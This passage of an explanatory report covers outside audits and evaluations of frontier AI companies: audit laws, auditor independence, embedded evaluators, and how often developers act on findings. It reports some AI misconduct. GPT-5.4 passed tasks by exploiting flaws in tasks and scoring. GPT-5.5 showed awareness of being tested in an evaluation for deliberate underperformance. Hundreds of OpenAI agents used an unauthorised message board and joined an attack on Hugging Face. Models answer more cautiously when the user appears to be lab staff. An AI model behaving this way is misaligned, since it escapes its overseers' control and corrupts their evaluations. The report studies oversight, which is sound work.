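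An independent board seems the best of these options, because neither the developers nor the auditors would control it. It would still need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for developers or evaluators. It would also have to revise its standards quickly without letting companies weaken them. Until such a board exists, Illinois developers will decide whether an auditor is competent, and the state can object only afterwards.

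### Would audits protect companies more than the public?

The history of SB 813 is the strongest evidence for this worry. An early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model then injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

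Suppose a certifier approves a model after three weeks of tests, and six months later the model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Under the early version of the law, a patient who sued the developer would have had to overcome the presumption, probably without access to the certifier's evidence. Under the final law, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can still cite it in court, but the patient's lawyer can answer that it lasted three weeks and left out the kind of attack that occurred.

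Certification under SB 813 was always voluntary, and the legal protection offered by the original presumption would have given developers a strong incentive to seek it. Without that protection, many may decide that an audit is not worth the trouble. Illinois avoids this problem by making audits compulsory. A state that prefers voluntary audits could offer a smaller reward, such as an advantage in bidding for government contracts, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend. That reward would not weaken an injured person's legal claim if the audit turned out to be poor.

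### Who stands to profit

Many of the people calling for frontier audits belong to organisations that could be paid for them. The AAL proposal lists authors from the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, the testing company UL Solutions, and AIUC, which runs the AIUC-1 certification scheme. Another author works for Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of that bill. No author lists an affiliation with a frontier developer. The proposal notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

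Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and audits companies for AIUC-1. Her criticism of the accord is easy to check and seems correct, but the remedy she favours, accredited assessors and minimum qualifications, would suit firms like hers. Accountants are moving into the same market. Desai mentions that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, now offer a joint service that combines AIUC-1 with a common type of security audit. In California, licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the new rules on reporting and independence because their professional board supervises them.

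Frontier developers alone are a small market for auditors. If the six companies in the accord each bought a $1 million audit every year, auditors would earn $6 million in total. They could earn far more if ordinary businesses that build or use AI also had to be audited, so their advice about extending audits to those businesses deserves more scepticism than their advice about auditing OpenAI or Google.

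Developers' payments may influence audits more than auditors' ambitions do. A specialised evaluator has so few possible clients that losing one could seriously harm its business. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits, and they want other funding arrangements explored at the lower levels too. Illinois and California both let the company pay, and a developer that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different firm the following year.

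## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies and what companies did with their findings

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers starting in 2028. Until then, outsiders mostly need a developer's permission to study unreleased models or anything else inside the company. A few groups have done such work since 2023, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of them work almost like employees. These evaluators have told the public things it could not have learned otherwise. There is much less public evidence that the companies fixed the problems the evaluators found.

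### Three evaluators and what they test

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people who test or supervise it. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests whether models could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, how well they act without supervision, and how easily people can get around their safeguards.

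OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation of its GPT-5.4 model by METR, an outside evaluator. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can probably complete, based on how long the task would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When people read through the model's attempts, they found that it had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the task or the scoring. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

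Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when led to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate steps, and in 52% of these samples found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. It found no such signs in the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have found the result more reassuring than it was.

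The British institute found that models score higher on simulated cyberattacks when testers let them use more computing. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator with too little money or time will therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do.

### Access, time and money

OpenAI says that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside teams use their own methods. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that grades companies on safety, that these teams also received the final release candidates for o3. METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI said in 2025 that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers.

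Evaluators often have little time for testing. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of tests. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If these suggest a worrying increase in ability, testers spend another week or two on manual work. The most thorough tests, which may compare people with and without the model's help, can take several weeks. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time than usual to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

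Payment arrangements for outside evaluators vary. The institute is a public body. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access and tokens. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's own staff, rather than the evaluators, rated how harmful the model's answers were and wrote the reports.

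*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about two outside evaluations per card on average. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. As with the EU's platform audits, this raises the concern that auditors depend on their clients.

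METR avoids the financial part of that problem but still needs access. Its website lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download.

### One METR assessment from agreement to publication

In August 2026, METR began investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The question matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one.

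METR and Anthropic first agreed on what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the removed material. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

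The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models.

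The central calculation compares how fast Anthropic's index, which combines its models' results on many benchmarks, rose in two periods. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

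METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It stressed how uncertain both figures were. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and did not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks.

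Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published the report on 5 November, a week after its work at the company ended. The report included a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

Readers still learned that Anthropic had a more precise private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. Its public August report had said that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.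 The public wording would also have fit a speedup of 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement but could not require Anthropic to act on it.

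### Employee-like access at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for work in which independent evaluators have much the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR did the first one in March 2026. This access can reveal things that no test of a released model would. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR examined their behaviour from inside OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

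Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, partly so that outsiders could verify a promise to slow down. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

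| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions, but not veto publication | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. They include the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

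How much Anthropic redacts will depend on what counts as sensitive. Amodei's proposal allowed the company to redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or a security risk, and he said it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. As written, these terms are stricter than the agreement for the August assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. But nearly all the evidence about how a company speeds up its research is proprietary, so Anthropic could probably have justified many of the same deletions under the newer terms.

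In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says a company that reserves this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Anthropic defends the practice by arguing that some details would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators see them and publish reasoned conclusions. This works only if readers trust the evaluator. METR's table of missing evidence at least shows readers which conclusions depend on that trust.

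### Whether embedded evaluators can stay independent

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

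Working inside the company could make this worse. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, join the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is hard to arrange from a distance. Rotating the auditors assigned to each company might reduce the problem while keeping that access.

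In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models give more cautious answers and reason at greater length when the user appears to be an employee of an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. An embedded evaluator who uses company equipment may look like an employee, and so may see somewhat better behaviour than the public does.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. An evaluator can be too friendly with a company's staff and still share a political outlook that the company's supporters dislike. If evaluators disclosed both kinds of connection, readers could judge for themselves.

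Accenture's financial interests could compromise its independence as an evaluator of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to alarm them. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

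Aswad (2026), in the Just Security article *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Neither Anthropic nor METR is known to have answered her directly. A month earlier, Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators make its responsibility for safety easier to verify but do not reduce it.

METR's record so far is better than you would expect from the strongest criticism. In May 2026 it published a review finding that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support one of the company's main safety claims, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. It is reassuring that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic, but a conclusion that threatened a profitable release would be a harder test for both organisations.

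### How often companies responded

A finding can reach the public without leading to any change. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler (Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), looks for such changes. It draws on 449 reports on frontier models from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026, and narrows down the results in three steps.

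1. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in the reports.
2. They classified 211 of these as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks.
3. They checked which of these met criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, and 179 did.

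They then searched for a response from the company. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The table applies this definition to an invented case in which an evaluator finds that a model will help users break into computers.

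| What happens next | Does it count as a response? |
|---|---|
| The company retrains the model and says nothing | No, because there is no public record |
| The company announces "stronger safeguards" | No, because it names no specific measure |
| The company describes a new filter but does not mention the finding | No, because it does not attribute the change |
| The evaluator reports that the company fixed the problem | No, because the company did not document it |
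| The company says it added the filter because of the finding | Yes, if the filter is proportionate to the risk |

Of the 179 findings, 154 (86.0%) had no such response. Casper and his co-authors also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

They then compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend borrowing those industries' formal rules on access, responses, repairs, verification and follow-up. The EU already requires online platforms to answer each of their auditor's recommendations in writing. If AI developers had the same duty, anyone could see which findings they had rejected, and why.

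### What the 86% figure can support

It would be wrong to conclude that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. The 25 documented responses depend on two unknown rates, namely how often companies fix a problem and how often they announce the fix and credit the evaluator:

Share of findings with a documented response = share fixed × share of fixes that the company documents and attributes

Companies documented and attributed fixes for 14% of the problems. If they do this for half of their fixes, they fixed about 28% of the problems, and if they do it for one fix in five, about 70%. The study's data are consistent with either figure, and companies have ordinary reasons not to disclose fixes. A detailed announcement can help attackers who still have access to an older version, and developers often combine many small changes in one release.

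The sample may also make companies look worse than they are. The British institute often tests models before release, which gives a developer time to fix a problem privately. If evaluators leave such problems out of their published reports, the published findings will overrepresent problems that nobody fixed. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. A developer of a downloadable model may be unable to respond fully, because it cannot recall copies people already have.

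Other errors would make companies look better. A company that persuades an evaluator not to publish a finding keeps it out of the count. A documented fix may not work, and the definition does not require anyone to test it. Casper was also the lead author of the 2024 paper that called for deeper access for auditors. He therefore had a position on the subject before he began, although the criteria for significant risk were set in advance.

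The study's conclusion is more cautious than its headline figure. It finds limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This would be true even if developers had fixed most of the problems, and it matters because customers and regulators also have to rely on public evidence. No developer is known to have replied to the study.

Evaluators could repeat each failed test on the developer's next model, much as the re-audit of face analysis software did after Gender Shades. They would not need to wait for companies to announce anything. If most of the problems had disappeared, companies' silence about their fixes would matter less. A repeat test would not prove that the original finding caused the fix, but it would show whether users were still exposed to the problem.

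### Two fixes

In March 2026, METR tested the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and gave the company a 26-page report on the results (METR, 2026). Anthropic has since corrected some of the weaknesses METR found. This information comes from METR, so the Belfer Center's definition would exclude the corrections if Anthropic has not described them itself.

In the second case, Anthropic published a report in February arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published one review of the original and another that took account of the expected changes.

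The first fix made it harder for an AI agent to misbehave unnoticed. The second concerned only what Anthropic told the public and would not have made any model safer. Both problems were in material that outsiders could not have fully examined without Anthropic's help.

### Who has to prove what

Some critics think outside evaluation does harm even when evaluators do it well. A developer can usually release a model unless somebody shows it is dangerous. Evaluators try to show this, often in a few weeks and with limited access. If they find nothing, the company can cite their work as reassurance, even though they may have missed something. The critics argue that this puts the burden of proof on the public, and that a company whose product might cause a catastrophe should have to prove the product is safe. Drug companies, for example, must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling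 it.

Who has the burden of proof matters most when tests are unreliable. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and evaluators detect half of the dangerous ones with no false alarms. If models are released unless evaluators find a danger, five dangerous models reach the public. Suppose instead that developers must prove a model is safe before releasing it, and can do so for 60 of the 90 safe models and, by mistake, one of the dangerous ones. This rule lets through only one dangerous model but also holds back 30 safe ones. People who think a dangerous model could kill millions will gladly accept that tradeoff, but people who expect ordinary, repairable harm may not.

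The British institute wrote in its early account that the science was too young for tests to certify a system as safe. If that is still true, requiring proof of safety would amount to banning new frontier models. Some of the critics would welcome a ban, but those who want AI development to continue have to say what evidence would be enough.

Defenders of evaluation reply that today's voluntary evaluations train the people and develop the methods that stricter rules would need. They say legislators will hesitate to require tests that nobody knows how to run, and a regulator cannot quickly hire experts who all work for the companies it regulates. A commentary in Fortune (2026) on the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create independent oversight, argues that compulsory verification would make this work a field of its own and move expertise out of the companies.

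Events in 2026 partly support that answer. Illinois now requires audits by people with frontier safety experience, and such people exist largely because of voluntary work. But neither the Illinois law nor the EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to get an outside evaluator's approval before releasing a model, so the burden has shifted only slightly.

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* attributes part of evaluations' political success to their inoffensiveness, since they seem scientifically neutral and cost companies little as long as the requirements stay low. Legislators who have required an evaluation may feel that they have dealt with the problem. It is hard to know whether stricter laws would have passed without evaluations, so neither the claim that they crowd out regulation nor the claim that they lead to it has been proven.

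METR's reviews of risk reports suggest a middle course, in which the developer has to argue in writing that the risk is low and an outsider judges the argument. In its May review, METR wrote that if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Under a rule that put the burden of proof on developers, Anthropic would have needed a better argument before the release.
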